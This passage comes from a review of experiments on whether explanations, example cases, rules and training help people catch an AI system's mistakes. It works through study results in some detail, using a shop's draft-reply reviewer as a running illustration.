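When the AI was wrong, people with feature explanations did much worse than they had alone, while people with examples did about as well as they had alone. The income task had only two possible answers, so these results convert to a d′ of about 0.2 with feature explanations and 1.0 with examples.

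Each figure for wrong predictions shown with an explanation comes from only 39 decisions by 13 people, and the drop with feature explanations was reliable only for biographies. Nobody saw the predictions without an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether the feature explanations misled people or the predictions alone would have.

Most of the examples' advantage came from cases where the model had been wrong about both similar people shown as examples. These pairs appeared with 23 of the 78 wrong predictions and none of the 130 correct ones.

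| Examples beside a wrong prediction | Decisions | Correct alone | Correct with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model wrong about both similar people | 23 | 65% | 87% |
| Model right about at least one | 55 | 42% | 25% |

Without a pair of past mistakes as a warning, people did worse than they had alone and hardly better than with feature explanations (21% across both tasks). The feature explanations also showed a possible sign of error when the weights for and against a prediction were nearly equal, but participants rarely noticed it.

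A sentence such as "the model was wrong about the two most similar people" would have given the same warning without an example, so the result is better evidence for showing people a model's mistakes than for showing them examples. But examples also helped in ways that a warning could not. One participant learned from a similar biography that an organisation was involved in teaching, and changed an answer from psychologist to teacher. By contrast, another participant complained that highlighted words made them "think less". Of the 11 people who preferred feature explanations, seven had done better with examples.

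These tasks may be a poor guide to checking current systems. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) reused them with AI models in place of the human participants and reports that the models were so accurate on the biographies without advice that there was little room for explanations to help.

### Examples taken only from the model's successes

In *Are Explanations Helpful?*, Wang and Yin (2021) ran a much larger experiment. They asked 782 people to predict whether defendants would reoffend within two years, and 561 people to judge whether spruce or fir was the main tree in an area. Each person made 32 decisions, answering each one before and again after seeing a model's prediction. Some saw no explanation, while others saw similar past cases, a counterfactual (a change to the input that would have changed the prediction), or one of two kinds of feature explanation.

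Casolin and colleagues, who later ran their own comparison, say that feature explanations in Wang and Yin's experiment helped people accept correct predictions and reject wrong ones, and that examples did not. Valerie Chen and colleagues agree that examples did worse, but they cite the experiment as evidence that feature explanations increase overreliance. Both descriptions could be accurate if they refer to different tasks or different kinds of feature explanation. Wang and Yin report that the effects of explanations differed greatly between the two tasks, one about reoffending and the other about forests. In a pilot, 83% of people said they knew more about reoffending than about forests.

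The examples were also less informative than those in the income task. Valerie Chen and colleagues point out that Wang and Yin showed participants only past cases that the model had predicted correctly, one with the same prediction as the new case and one with a different prediction. Participants could not learn from these examples where the model failed. The examples in the insulin experiment had the same limitation.

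### Photographs that match a wrong answer

Morrison and colleagues (2023) had people identify birds with an AI's help, using photographs or written feature explanations, and varied whether the explanations were correct. According to Baer and colleagues, incorrect explanations lowered people's accuracy, especially that of non-experts. Correct examples of a species that the AI had wrongly named were more likely to mislead experts. An expert who sees two genuine photographs of the named species may take them as support for the AI's answer, although they show nothing about the bird in question.

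Morrison and colleagues did not compare the two formats directly, because the photographs and the text contained different information. The AI was also far more accurate than many participants, so these participants could do well just by following it.

Casolin, Salim and Newell tried to make the comparison fairer in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*. They asked 274 people, mostly psychology students and online workers, to identify birds in 12 photographs using a reference picture of each species. The AI was right about seven of the 12, about as well as people did alone. Participants gave a first answer, saw the AI's suggestion, and could then change their answer. Some saw no explanation, and others saw a picture with the areas that influenced the AI marked, two similar photographs, or two similar photographs with such areas marked.

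| Explanation | Kept a correct answer when the AI was wrong | Switched from a wrong answer when the AI was right | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.8% | 41.1% | 66.9% |
| Features | 83.7% | 33.1% | 65.5% |
| Examples | 79.3% | 49.0% | 65.4% |
| Both | 72.7% | 50.4% | 63.4% |

People who saw examples followed the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. If we count refusing to switch to the AI's answer as flagging it, d′ is about 1.0 without an explanation, 0.5 with features, 0.8 with examples and 0.6 with both. These values are rough because they use averages across people and leave out cases where the AI's answer and the participant's first answer were both right or both wrong.

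The differences are also uncertain. The two groups that saw examples, combined, kept their correct answers less often than the group with no explanation, by somewhere between 1 and 25 percentage points. They did not differ reliably from the group that saw feature explanations on this measure.

Examples did help people predict the AI's answers. In a second part of the experiment, participants saw only the explanation and guessed which species the AI had named. When the AI was wrong and both photographs showed the species it had named, people with examples guessed correctly about 34 percentage points more often than people with feature explanations.

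### Why some examples expose errors and others hide them

The two experiments gave people different information. Casolin and colleagues left out the true answers and the AI's past predictions because a feature explanation contains neither, so their experiment is the better test of format. Valerie Chen and colleagues included both, which gave people a reason to doubt the model that they could not have found in the new case alone.

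The way the software selected the bird photographs may also have made the model's errors harder to notice. It chose training images that the model represented internally much like the new one. A model that mistakes one gull for another will probably represent the bird as similar to gulls of the wrong species, so the examples repeat the mistake instead of providing independent evidence. The shop would have the same problem if its system picked the earlier replies it found most similar to the Norwegian question, and all of them concerned domestic customers.

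Examples can reveal an error without showing the model's record if people can see that the examples don't match the new case, as with the churros and sweet potato fries in the food experiment. Valerie Chen and colleagues describe an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which typical images of each category led to less overreliance than feature explanations. Participants rated how similar the images were to the new image, which may have made them notice mismatches. Two gulls are harder to tell apart than churros and fries, and Casolin and colleagues did not ask for such ratings.

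Some explanations may persuade people without helping them tell good suggestions from bad ones. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people answered a question and then saw an AI's suggestion with a written explanation, a bar chart, highlighted words or no explanation. People without AI experience who saw written explanations switched to the AI's answer in 77% of cases where it was right and they had been wrong, and in 73% of cases where it misled them. Bar charts did little better among people with AI experience, who switched in 53% of cases where the AI was right and 59% of cases where it misled them.

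*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared several kinds of explanation in a task where people checked claims with an AI's help, and found no reliable difference in overreliance between them. Participants reported using the explanations more when the AI was right than when it was wrong, so they may have consulted them less when they needed a warning.

Effort could also explain some of the conflict. In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, a simulated AI named one of four exits and was right 80% of the time. It explained its answer with a path to that exit, which went through a wall whenever the answer was wrong. Highlighting the path reduced overreliance in large mazes, which are hard to solve alone, but not reliably in small or medium ones. Describing the path in words ("left, up, right") was no better than giving no explanation. When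 the researchers coloured the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall, the 15 people who saw it accepted no wrong answers.

By this account, the pairs of past mistakes in the income task worked because participants could spot them at a glance. Judging whether a person's age deserved so much weight took more thought, and people sometimes rejected correct predictions because they disagreed with a weight. But ease of checking can't be the whole explanation, because two photographs are also easy to look at, and they help only if comparing them is more likely to raise doubts when the AI is wrong.

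None of the experiments described here that compared examples with feature explanations varied effort separately from content. Researchers could do so by showing people the same two similar cases, with the true answers either visible or hidden. Another group could instead read a one-sentence summary of the model's record on those cases. If the summary helped as much as the cases with visible answers, that would suggest people had benefited from the record, not from the example format.

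### What an explanation contains and what people use

An explanation can contain useful information that people ignore, or information they already have. Guo and colleagues separate these possibilities by comparing real people with an ideal reasoner who knows how often each piece of information goes with each correct answer. They calculate three quantities:

information in the explanation = ideal score with the explanation − ideal score with only the base rate

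information people lacked = ideal score with people's answers and the explanation − ideal score with people's answers alone

benefit to people = people's score with the explanation − people's score without it

The base rate is how often each answer is correct overall. With the shop's 100 drafts, someone who knew only the base rate could score at most 80%, the same as Reviewer C. An explanation contains useful information if the ideal reasoner could use it to beat that score.

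Guo and colleagues applied these measures to an earlier experiment in which people tried to recognise fake hotel reviews. Highlighted words and similar reviews each contained about 40 to 50% of the useful information in the full text. They would have supplied roughly 26 to 39% of the information missing from people's unaided answers.

| Explanation | Gain in people's accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
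|---|---|---|
| Highlighted words | 10 points | 7 to 13 |
| Similar reviews | 8 points | 4 to 11 |
| Randomly highlighted words | 7 points | 3 to 10 |

The intervals overlap too much to show that highlights were better than examples. The gain from random highlights is more surprising, because they didn't indicate which words mattered. Perhaps any highlighting made people read more carefully or trust the AI more. A gain in accuracy therefore does not show that people used the information in an explanation.

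The results differed when people judged whether reviews of books and beer were positive. Some explanations contained useful information, but the answers people gave without them already reflected nearly all of it. Average accuracy changed by no more than two percentage points. For a medical decision based partly on chest X-rays, examples contained more useful information than feature explanations, but neither added much to the decisions of simulated doctors.

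In the shop, shading the word "boots" repeats something the employee can already read in the customer's question. A list of the system's past postage errors would give her new information, but she would still have to notice that it was relevant. The three measures can't show whether she would catch more errors, because Guo and colleagues calculated accuracy across all cases together, not separately for right and wrong AI advice.

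### Rules for judging loan applications

There is less evidence on rules. Chae, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making*, asked 179 people to accept or reject four loan applications. A model had predicted two outcomes correctly and two incorrectly. Participants decided first with only the prediction, then again after seeing an if-then rule, a list of influential features or a counterfactual. The researchers told half of them that the model was 96% accurate and the other half that it was 63% accurate, though everyone saw the same predictions.

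Rules made little difference to people's decisions. Among those who believed the model was 96% accurate, the average score fell from 2.27 to 2.23 out of four, while confidence rose from 3.88 to 4.07 out of five. The rise in confidence was not statistically reliable (p = .076), so it is only weak evidence that rules can make people more confident without improving their decisions. People also rated rules the simplest and most satisfying explanations.

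The averages also reveal how many wrong predictions people rejected. Agreeing with a correct prediction adds one point to both the score and the agreement count, while rejecting a wrong one adds a point only to the score. With two predictions of each kind,

wrong predictions rejected = 1 + (score − agreement) / 2

Across both accuracy groups, people who saw rules rejected about 28% of wrong predictions both before and after the explanation. Among people who saw feature explanations, that share rose from about 21% to 32%, while the share of correct predictions they rejected rose only from about 14% to 16%. Feature explanations reliably reduced agreement with the model but did not reliably improve scores (p = .096).

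Only counterfactuals reliably improved scores, by 0.31 points on average, but the reported figures are inconsistent. Score and agreement can add up to at most six, because nobody can both agree with a wrong prediction and be correct. In the group that gained most from counterfactuals, the reported averages after the explanation were 2.84 and 3.48, which add up to 6.32. At least one of these averages must be wrong, so the result is weak evidence for counterfactuals until someone repeats the experiment.

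### Rules are easier to read than to remember

*Rules or Weights?* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) compared rules and feature weights that described a model's behaviour across all cases. The 340 participants predicted how an AI would classify wines or mushrooms from six measurements. The rules formed a small decision tree, in which each answer leads to another question or a final classification. The weights showed how much to multiply each measurement by before adding the results. A third group saw a mixture of both. Participants practised with feedback, and they saw the explanation on some trials but not others.

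| Correct predictions of the AI's answer | Explanation visible | Explanation hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Rules, mushrooms | 78.7% | 63.9% |
| Rules, wine | 74.8% | 63.9% |

People scored 11 to 15 points lower when they had to remember the rules than when they could see them. Hiding the weights made no reliable difference. For wine, people working from memory scored higher with weights than with rules (72.3% against 63.9%). For mushrooms, people who could see the explanation scored higher with rules than with weights (78.7% against 65.6%).

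Rawshan and colleagues suggest that the mushroom data suited rules because the effect of one feature depended more on the others. The shop's policy has the same structure, because a customer in Norway pays for return postage unless the boots are faulty. A rule can state that exception directly, but fixed weights for "Norway" and "faulty" can only be added together.

The drop in accuracy suggests that the shop should keep a complicated rule beside the drafts rather than rely on the employee to remember it from training. A rule like "Check the postage on foreign orders" has only one condition, so she would probably remember it more easily than a decision tree. The people in this experiment may have been better than average at using explanations, because the researchers excluded another 300 who failed a comprehension test. The participants also only predicted the AI's answers and didn't judge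 whether those answers were right.

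## Trials of training reviewers before they work with an AI

Unlike help shown beside each draft, onboarding (training before the work starts) depends on people's memory. Researchers have tried onboarding with rules, with examples and with both.

### Learning to spot fake hotel reviews

*Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (Lai, Liu and Tan, 2020) compared the two formats most directly. The study used 1,600 reviews of Chicago hotels, half genuine and half written by paid writers who had imagined a stay. A simple model trained on most of these reviews classified the rest with 86% accuracy, and the researchers wanted to teach people the patterns it had found.

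Some participants read six guidelines from scientific papers on fake reviews. For example, fake reviews tend to use more superlatives and to mention things outside the hotel, such as a husband or a business trip, while genuine ones include more about the room's layout. Other participants worked through ten example reviews. They guessed whether each one was fake, then saw the right answer, the model's answer and the ten words that had influenced the model most. The examples were chosen at random or by one of two algorithms. Another group got both guidelines and examples, and a control group got no training. All 480 participants, 80 in each group, then judged 20 new reviews without help.

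Trained participants were right about 60% of the time, in a task where guessing would be right about 50% of the time. People who had read the guidelines did reliably better than the control group (p = .018), and so did people who had seen random examples (p = .007). No kind of training was reliably better than any other, although Lai and colleagues had predicted that examples would beat guidelines, that selected examples would beat random ones, and that combining guidelines with examples would work best.

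The formats may still differ slightly. Each person did 20 reviews, so luck alone would make their scores vary by about 11 percentage points, and an experiment of this size would often miss a gap of less than five points.

Participants were more likely to call the guidelines useful than the random examples (p = .048). Of those who got guidelines and examples, 90% found the training useful, although they were no more accurate than the others.

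Lai and colleagues interviewed 16 students to see how people used each format. All eight who had read the guidelines remembered a couple of them and applied them. Of the 12 who had seen examples, seven just memorised words, such as "Chicago" as a sign of a fake, and all 12 were confused about why the model had picked those words. A few worked out a principle much like one of the guidelines, and one formed a theory about the length of reviews.

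This experiment tested whether people could recognise fake reviews. The participants had no AI output to check, so it didn't test whether they could catch an AI's errors. The model had also classified every training example correctly, so nobody could have learned from the examples where it fails. In the shop, this would be like teaching the employee what a correct reply looks like, using only drafts that the system got right.

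In a second experiment, another 480 people trained with both guidelines and examples, and most also got help from the model during the test. Accuracy rose to about 70% when the words most important to the model's prediction appeared in colours that showed whether they pointed to a fake or a genuine review. Adding the model's answer made no reliable difference. Only 26 of the 320 people with this kind of help did better than the model on their 20 reviews, so most would have scored at least as well by copying it.

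### Choosing examples that reveal a failure

In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) wrote an algorithm that chooses examples of an AI's failures to teach people when it is likely to be wrong. They assumed, as exemplar theories do, that people judge a new case by its resemblance to cases they remember. In their model, if a new case is close enough to a training example, the person does whatever would have been best in that example. Otherwise, they do what they would have done without training.

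A computer can simulate such a learner and calculate how many mistakes she would make after seeing any set of examples. The algorithm picks examples one at a time. It tries every candidate with different sizes of neighbourhood, meaning the group of similar cases around the example, and keeps the combination that prevents the most mistakes. It then repeats the search for the mistakes that remain. In the version the researchers used with people, a neighbourhood can contain only cases where the same choice is best, either trusting the AI or not.

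Suppose the shop's employee would otherwise approve every draft. One candidate example has a neighbourhood of 12 wrong drafts about foreign orders, another has five about sale items, and a third has four about boots from Scandinavia, all of them among the 12. The algorithm picks the foreign example first and the sale example second. Picking the Scandinavian example would add nothing, because the first example already covers those drafts.

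The researchers proved that the set chosen by this step-by-step search prevents at least 63% (1 − 1/*e*) as many mistakes as the best possible set of the same size. The proof assumes that the learner never extends a lesson to a case where it is wrong, but real people often do.

Each example then becomes a short lesson with four steps. The person first answers a question or hands it to the AI. She then learns the correct answer and what the AI would have said. Next she sees two more examples from the edge of the neighbourhood, one where she should trust the AI and one where she should not, along with ten words typical of the neighbourhood. Finally, she writes down a rule in her own words. The third step resembles the comparison of two cases in the negotiation experiments, but here nobody tells her the principle afterwards.

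### Half of the participants found the rule

Mozannar and colleagues tested the method with questions about pairs of paragraphs from Wikipedia. They had removed a sentence from each pair, so some questions were hard to answer without help. Their simulated AI was always right on some of 11 topics, such as music or football, and always wrong on the others. Fifty people each had nine lessons and then took a 15-question test, on which the AI would get seven questions right and eight wrong. They could hand a question to the AI but could not see its answer first. The rules they had written stayed on screen.

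Half of these participants (25 of 50) wrote correct rules, which said that the AI was good or bad at a particular topic. Another 14 wrote rules of the wrong kind or scope, such as "AI is good at people" when the topic was musicians, and 11 wrote something irrelevant. Participants with correct rules scored 62.8 out of 100 for how closely their answers matched the correct ones, reliably higher than the 53.5 scored by the others.

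The participants sorted themselves into these two groups, and those who found the rule may have been more careful readers, so we can't conclude that finding the rule made people better at the task. Those who found it also did better on the questions they answered themselves (73.9 against 60.6), which could be because they chose the right questions to keep or because they read the paragraphs more closely.

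People who had worked out correct rules for when to trust the AI scored 53.4 on the questions they handed over to it. Handing over questions at random would have given about 47. Someone who followed the rules perfectly would have scored close to 100, at least on the topics in the lessons, by handing over only questions that the AI gets right. People therefore hardly used their rules when choosing which questions to hand over, even though they had the rules in front of them.

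Taught participants as a whole scored about the same as 50 people who had no lessons (58.2 against 57.6). But the taught group was at a disadvantage, because the untaught group could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. If we count answering a question oneself as flagging the AI, the published averages imply that taught people flagged about 49% of the AI's wrong answers and 40% of its correct ones, while untaught people flagged about 61% and 39%. These rough estimates suggest that seeing an answer gave people more useful information than nine lessons about the system.

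A third group of 50 saw examples chosen by an older method, with important words highlighted but without the contrasting pairs or the typical words. Only 14 wrote correct rules, reliably fewer than the 25 in the first group. Contrasting pairs may therefore help people find a rule, although the two groups also saw different examples.

### Examples with a description of the failure

If half of the learners miss the rule, a trainer could tell them what it is. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, built a system that writes the rules automatically. They tested it on a task in which people had to say whether blurred photographs of roads showed a traffic light.

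The system first collects decisions from untrained people. It converts each photograph into a list of numbers, with similar photographs getting similar numbers, and searches these numbers for regions where people trust the AI too much or too little. A language model then reads captions of 15 photographs inside a region and five outside it, and describes what sets the region apart. To improve the description, the system finds two counterexamples: the photograph outside the region that fits the description best and the one inside that fits it worst. The language model then writes a new description.

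For example, one region contained highways at night with no cars. The first description mentioned night, highways and weather, but not the lack of traffic. After the system found a busy city street at night as a counterexample, the language model added that the highway was clear and uncongested.

In training, a person judges one photograph from each region with the AI's help and learns whether she and the AI were right. She then reads the region's description, how accurate people and the AI are in that region, and whether to trust the AI there. She can also look through other photographs from the region. At the end, she repeats the lessons she got wrong.

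Some groups, with or without training, saw recommendations during the test. Beside each photograph from one of the regions, they saw the region's description and advice to rely on the AI or ignore it. The researchers ran a similar experiment with multiple-choice exam questions, in which people had help from GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI. Each group had about 50 people.

| Average accuracy | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
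|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with AI, no training | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Examples and described regions | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Examples alone | 80.4% | not tested |
| Recommendations alone | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| Examples, described regions and recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |

On traffic lights, only the group trained with examples and descriptions but no recommendations did reliably better than the untrained group (p = .042 after correction for multiple tests). It scored 2.2 points higher than the group trained with examples alone, but the 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published standard errors, runs from about −1.5 to 5.9 points, so the descriptions could have helped a lot or slightly hurt.

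Even a clear difference would have been hard to interpret, because the examples-only group learned about different regions. Those regions came from an older algorithm that looks for an AI's errors without considering what people do. The group also had no galleries of similar photographs and no accuracy figures for each region.

The descriptions were often too vague to be useful rules. One description of a region was "various scenes of city streets and highways" with varying weather, traffic and signs, which fits almost any photograph of a road. The improvement may therefore have come mostly from the galleries, the accuracy figures or the experience of seeing the AI fail. Researchers have also studied that experience in automation simulators.

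Everyone, including the untrained group, read a card that gave the AI's overall accuracy and listed types of photograph on which it did unusually well or badly. The card was in effect a short list of general rules about where the model fails, so the experiment measured what the training added to those rules.

Mozannar and colleagues report accuracy across all photographs, not separately for the AI's right and wrong answers. The AI was wrong on about 21 of every 100 photographs. If untrained people caught half of those errors, they must also have rejected about 16% of the correct answers to end up at 77.2% accuracy. Training could then have raised accuracy to 82.6% by increasing the share of errors people caught from 50% to 76%, with no change in the share of correct answers they rejected. It could also have done so by reducing the share of correct answers they rejected from 16% to 9%, without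 helping them catch more errors.

### Exam questions and bad recommendations

With exam questions, training made no difference. Recommendations alone seemed to lower accuracy (69.8%, against 75.0% for people who had neither training nor recommendations) and added about six seconds per question. The drop in accuracy was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple tests (p = .101).

People who saw only recommendations about when to trust the AI did somewhat better on traffic lights than the untrained group. MIT News' *Automated system teaches users when to collaborate with an AI assistant* is therefore too general in saying that giving recommendations without training led to worse performance. Hussein Mozannar, who led the research, told MIT News that recommendations seem to confuse people, who also dislike being told what to do.

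The recommendations may also have been poor. One advised people to ignore the AI because it was often wrong on questions about "different topics such as algebra, biology, public relations, and statistics", a description that could fit nearly every question in the test. In the researchers' published screenshot, this advice appears beside a question about which trait a child might inherit from his father. The AI had correctly answered that it was a gap between the teeth, so anyone who followed the advice would have rejected a correct answer.

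The researchers suggest that training failed because GPT-3.5 was much more accurate than the participants and gave convincing explanations. In MIT News, they say that the explanations already conveyed whether to trust the answer. If the explanations were convincing even when the answer was wrong, they would have hidden errors, but if they showed when to trust the AI, participants would already have had the information the training was meant to provide. Separate accuracy figures for right and wrong AI answers could have helped decide between these accounts.

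### Warnings beside the relevant cases

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, also showed information about failures beside the case, so reviewers didn't have to remember it. They used a simulated AI, which let them choose simple and severe failures. A note such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance" appeared only on the types of case that the AI often got wrong.

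The researchers recruited 225 people for three tasks. In each task, some people worked without the AI, some with it, and some with both the AI and the notes. Everyone judged 30 cases, of which 20 were ordinary and five came from each of two problem groups. The AI was right on 19 of the ordinary cases, two of the cases in one problem group, and one in the other.

| Task | AI right 40% of the time | AI right 20% of the time |
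|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | Reviews under 50 words | Reviews with more than three exclamation marks |
| Satellite images | Clouds and glaciers | Meadows and golf courses |
| Birds | Two species of wren | Two species of woodpecker |

For hotel reviews and birds, people with the AI and the notes were reliably more accurate than people without the AI, but not reliably more accurate than people who had the AI without notes. Only the second comparison would show whether the notes helped. For satellite images, accuracy was similar in all three conditions. People already got about 90% of these right alone and could see many of the AI's mistakes for themselves.

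The notes reliably improved accuracy in only one of the six problem groups, the woodpeckers. People could usually tell the two species apart without the AI, but did worse when they saw its wrong labels. People who also had the notes did better than those who had only the labels. The notes seem to have kept the wrong labels from overriding what people already knew.

In the reviews task, people could have benefited from the notes without knowing anything about fake reviews. Each review is either fake or genuine, so if the AI is right on only 20% of reviews with many exclamation marks, always choosing the opposite answer would be right 80% of the time. Yet the notes made no reliable difference on these reviews. Cabrera and colleagues think people didn't know whether to override the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong. A shop that marks a draft "often wrong" might leave its reviewers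 just as unsure, and would do better to write "check the postage".

The researchers also argue that the notes made people rely more on the AI when there was no note, which would help because the AI was usually right on those cases. Their evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because they do not report a reliable difference on ordinary cases between the two groups that had the AI, though both did better than the group without it. Such an effect could also be harmful. If the employee assumes that a draft without a warning is safe, she will be more likely to miss errors that nobody has written a warning for.

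### Which failure patterns are worth teaching

The failed training on exam questions led Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) to re-examine the whole method in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*. They considered three possible causes. GPT-3.5 might have had no failure patterns worth teaching, the software might have described them badly, or accuracy might have been the wrong measure of the benefit.

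They judge a pattern by two numbers:

coverage = wrong answers that fit the pattern / all wrong answers

error ratio = wrong answers that fit the pattern / correct answers that fit the pattern

Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong. If 60 answers fit a pattern and 20 of those are wrong, the pattern's coverage is 20/100 = 0.20 and its error ratio is 20/40 = 0.5. The table compares this pattern with a broader one and a narrower one.

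| Pattern | Answers that fit | Wrong answers among them | Coverage | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fits every answer | 1,000 | 100 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| Fits some answers | 60 | 20 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Fits very few answers | 5 | 4 | 0.04 | 4.00 |

The broad pattern covers every error but doesn't help people find them. The narrow pattern is nearly always a reliable warning, but people would need 25 like it to cover all the errors, far more than most could remember. A good pattern needs to be reasonably reliable and cover a reasonable share of the errors.

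A person who flags every answer that fits the pattern, and no others, has a hit rate equal to the pattern's coverage. With the middle pattern, she would catch 20% of the errors and wrongly flag 40 of the 900 correct answers (4.4%), for a d′ of about 0.9. If she instead used the pattern to choose which answers to check, one in three of those would be wrong, compared with one in ten if she chose at random.

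Stringham and colleagues consider an error ratio of 0.5 high enough to be worth teaching, but note that the right threshold depends on the task. In medicine, for instance, a lower ratio might justify a warning.

The threshold also depends on what the person can do after the warning. People got about 53% of the exam questions right without help. On a pattern with an error ratio of 0.5, the AI is right 67% of the time, so a person of average accuracy would usually do worse by ignoring it. Ignoring the AI would help that person only if it were right less than 53% of the time, which means an error ratio above about 0.9. This may be one reason the training didn't raise accuracy. The shop's employee is better off because she can look up the returns policy.

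### Finding the patterns and putting them into words

Stringham and colleagues sorted exam questions by subject, counted GPT-3.5's errors, and found patterns that could be taught. Every mathematics subject had an error ratio above 0.5. In health, two subjects did, and they accounted for 37% of the errors.

They then checked whether software could find these patterns without the subject labels. Another AI model compared each software-generated description with the true label and rated the match from 1 (none) to 5 (perfect). Its ratings agreed closely with a person's. The researchers judged that a description scoring 4 is usually detailed enough to teach, while one scoring 3 often leaves out something important and can mislead.

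The method behind the traffic-light and exam training averaged between 2.4 and 3.25, depending on the questions and the model that answered them. A simpler method gave a language model all the wrong answers at once and asked what they had in common. Its scores ranged from 2.2 to 4.5, with the highest on exam mathematics. For errors in abstract algebra, the simpler method's description mentioned advanced structures such as field extensions, while the older method's referred to "complex mathematical problem-solving and logical reasoning".

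These scores probably overstate how well all the methods work, because they measure how well a method recovers the known patterns but don't penalize it for adding false ones. An employee who learned one real pattern and three false ones would waste much of her time on good drafts.

### Predicting when the AI will fail

To test the last possible cause, Stringham and colleagues repeated the exam training but measured whether people would choose to use the AI. Twenty people read 20 exam questions and, without having to answer them, said whether they would use the AI for each, would not use it, or were uncertain. They then practised with feedback and learned the earlier experiment's descriptions of the AI's strengths and weaknesses. Finally, they judged the same 20 questions again.

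Eighteen of the 20 people improved. The average gain was 0.88 standard deviations (Cohen's d), which researchers usually call a large effect, and it was statistically significant (p = .0009). But no control group judged the questions twice without training, so some of the gain may have come from practice or from understanding the task better. The task was hard to understand. The researchers first tried online workers but trusted only two of the six to have followed the instructions, so they recruited doctoral students in language technology and their friends instead.

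The scoring raises a further doubt, because much of the improvement could have come from learning when to say that no lesson applied. Five of the 20 questions fitted none of the descriptions, and the correct answer to these was "uncertain". Nobody gave that answer before the training, and people gave it 63% of the time afterwards. That change alone would raise the average score by about 16 points. The total gain was 20 points for people without graduate training in computer science and 11 points for those with it. Recognising when no lesson applies is useful, but it is a different skill from predicting the AI's failures, and people could hardly have shown it before they saw the lessons.

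On some subjects, people became much worse.

| Subject | Correct before training | Correct after training |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| High school statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

The descriptions named most of the subjects on which people improved. They did not name the three subjects in the table on which people got worse, and people seem to have applied the closest description instead. According to one description, the AI did well on sociology, and people may have assumed that this included moral questions. Before training, they expected the AI to fail on 16 of the moral questions they saw, and afterwards on only three.

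Giving reviewers a rule about where a model is reliable can therefore make them miss errors they would otherwise have caught. If the shop told its employee that the system handles domestic returns well, she might approve a draft that wrongly promises free returns on sale boots. A few examples that fall just outside the rule might prevent this, much as the contrasting pairs were meant to, but this experiment did not test this.

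The participants also judged each question before the AI had answered it. At the shop, this would be like deciding whether to let the system draft a reply. Their judgments do not show whether someone who expected a failure would find the mistake in a fluent draft.

### Do stronger models have patterns to teach?

The newest models whose failures these researchers analysed, GPT-4o and Claude 3, date from 2024. It is therefore still unknown whether the much stronger models of 2026 fail in patterns that people could learn, and the older results point to several difficulties.

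Stringham and colleagues compared models on 4,900 school mathematics problems, sorted by the skill required. For GPT-3.5, five skills had an error ratio of at least 0.5, and together they covered 38% of its errors. For GPT-4o, only one skill reached that ratio, and it covered 11% of the model's errors. A person who learned this pattern perfectly and flagged only the answers that fitted it would miss the other 89%. The software also described the pattern poorly, with a best score of 3.7.

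The trend was not entirely consistent. Claude 3 Opus, then the strongest model in its family, had four such skills, and the smaller models in the family had seven each. But the problem had already appeared in 2021, when the team that ran the Wikipedia experiment examined one of the best question-answering models of the time. They found only a few small regions of error, which is partly why they used a simulated AI whose failures were easy to describe.

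A pattern with an error ratio below the threshold of 0.5 can still be useful when errors are rare. Suppose a system makes 100 errors in 10,000 drafts, and 200 drafts fit a pattern that includes 20 of the errors. The error ratio is only 0.11, but one in ten of the drafts that fit would be wrong, compared with one in a hundred overall, so the pattern would be a good guide to what to check. Finding it would take a lot of work, because someone would have to check about 10,000 drafts to collect those 100 errors.

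A general mathematics test may be a poor guide to failures in a particular workplace. A very capable system could still get a shop's foreign postage wrong if the shop's help page were out of date. A record of complaints would be enough for the shop to notice the error without an algorithm.

Any pattern of errors can disappear when the developer updates the model. The employee's lesson about foreign postage would then cause only needless checks, and she might not find out for months. Cabrera and colleagues suggest issuing new descriptions with each new version of a model. That is easier with a note beside the draft, which the shop can delete, than with a rule she has memorized.

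## Simulator studies of warnings and experienced failures

The shop could warn its employee that the system sometimes makes mistakes, instead of teaching her about particular failures. Such a warning is a very general rule that applies to every error without describing any of them. Researchers in Berlin tested whether a warning is enough or whether people also need to experience a failure. Their participants supervised an automated system in a simulated spacecraft.

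### Missed alarms and wrong diagnoses

The simulator, AutoCAMS, imitates a life-support system that keeps oxygen, pressure and temperature in a cabin within set limits. The system usually runs by itself, but occasionally a valve blocks, a tank leaks or a sensor breaks. An automated aid then sounds an alarm, names the fault and suggests how to deal with it. The operator decides whether to follow the suggestion.

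The person can also check the aid's work by looking at tank levels, gas flows and recent trends. Each reading appears only after a mouse click and disappears after ten seconds, so the researchers can measure how much the person checks. Two small extra tasks, such as writing down a value every minute, divide the person's attention.

People can make two kinds of error by relying on the aid. In an omission error, the person overlooks a fault because the aid didn't sound an alarm. In a commission error, the person acts on a wrong suggestion from the aid. Suppose the shop's system also marks messages that a manager should see. If the employee overlooks a serious complaint because the system didn't mark it, that is an omission error. Approving free returns for the customer in Norway is a commission error.

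### The first missed alarm

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), recruited 24 engineering students and analysed the results of 23. The students first learned to find faults without a diagnostic aid. The researchers then told all of them that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. During training, the aid detected all ten faults for one group but missed two of the ten for the other, and an experimenter gave feedback to make sure everyone in that second group knew about the misses.

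The test lasted 100 minutes and included 14 faults. The aid missed the 10th and 13th, gave a wrong diagnosis for the 14th, and handled the rest correctly.

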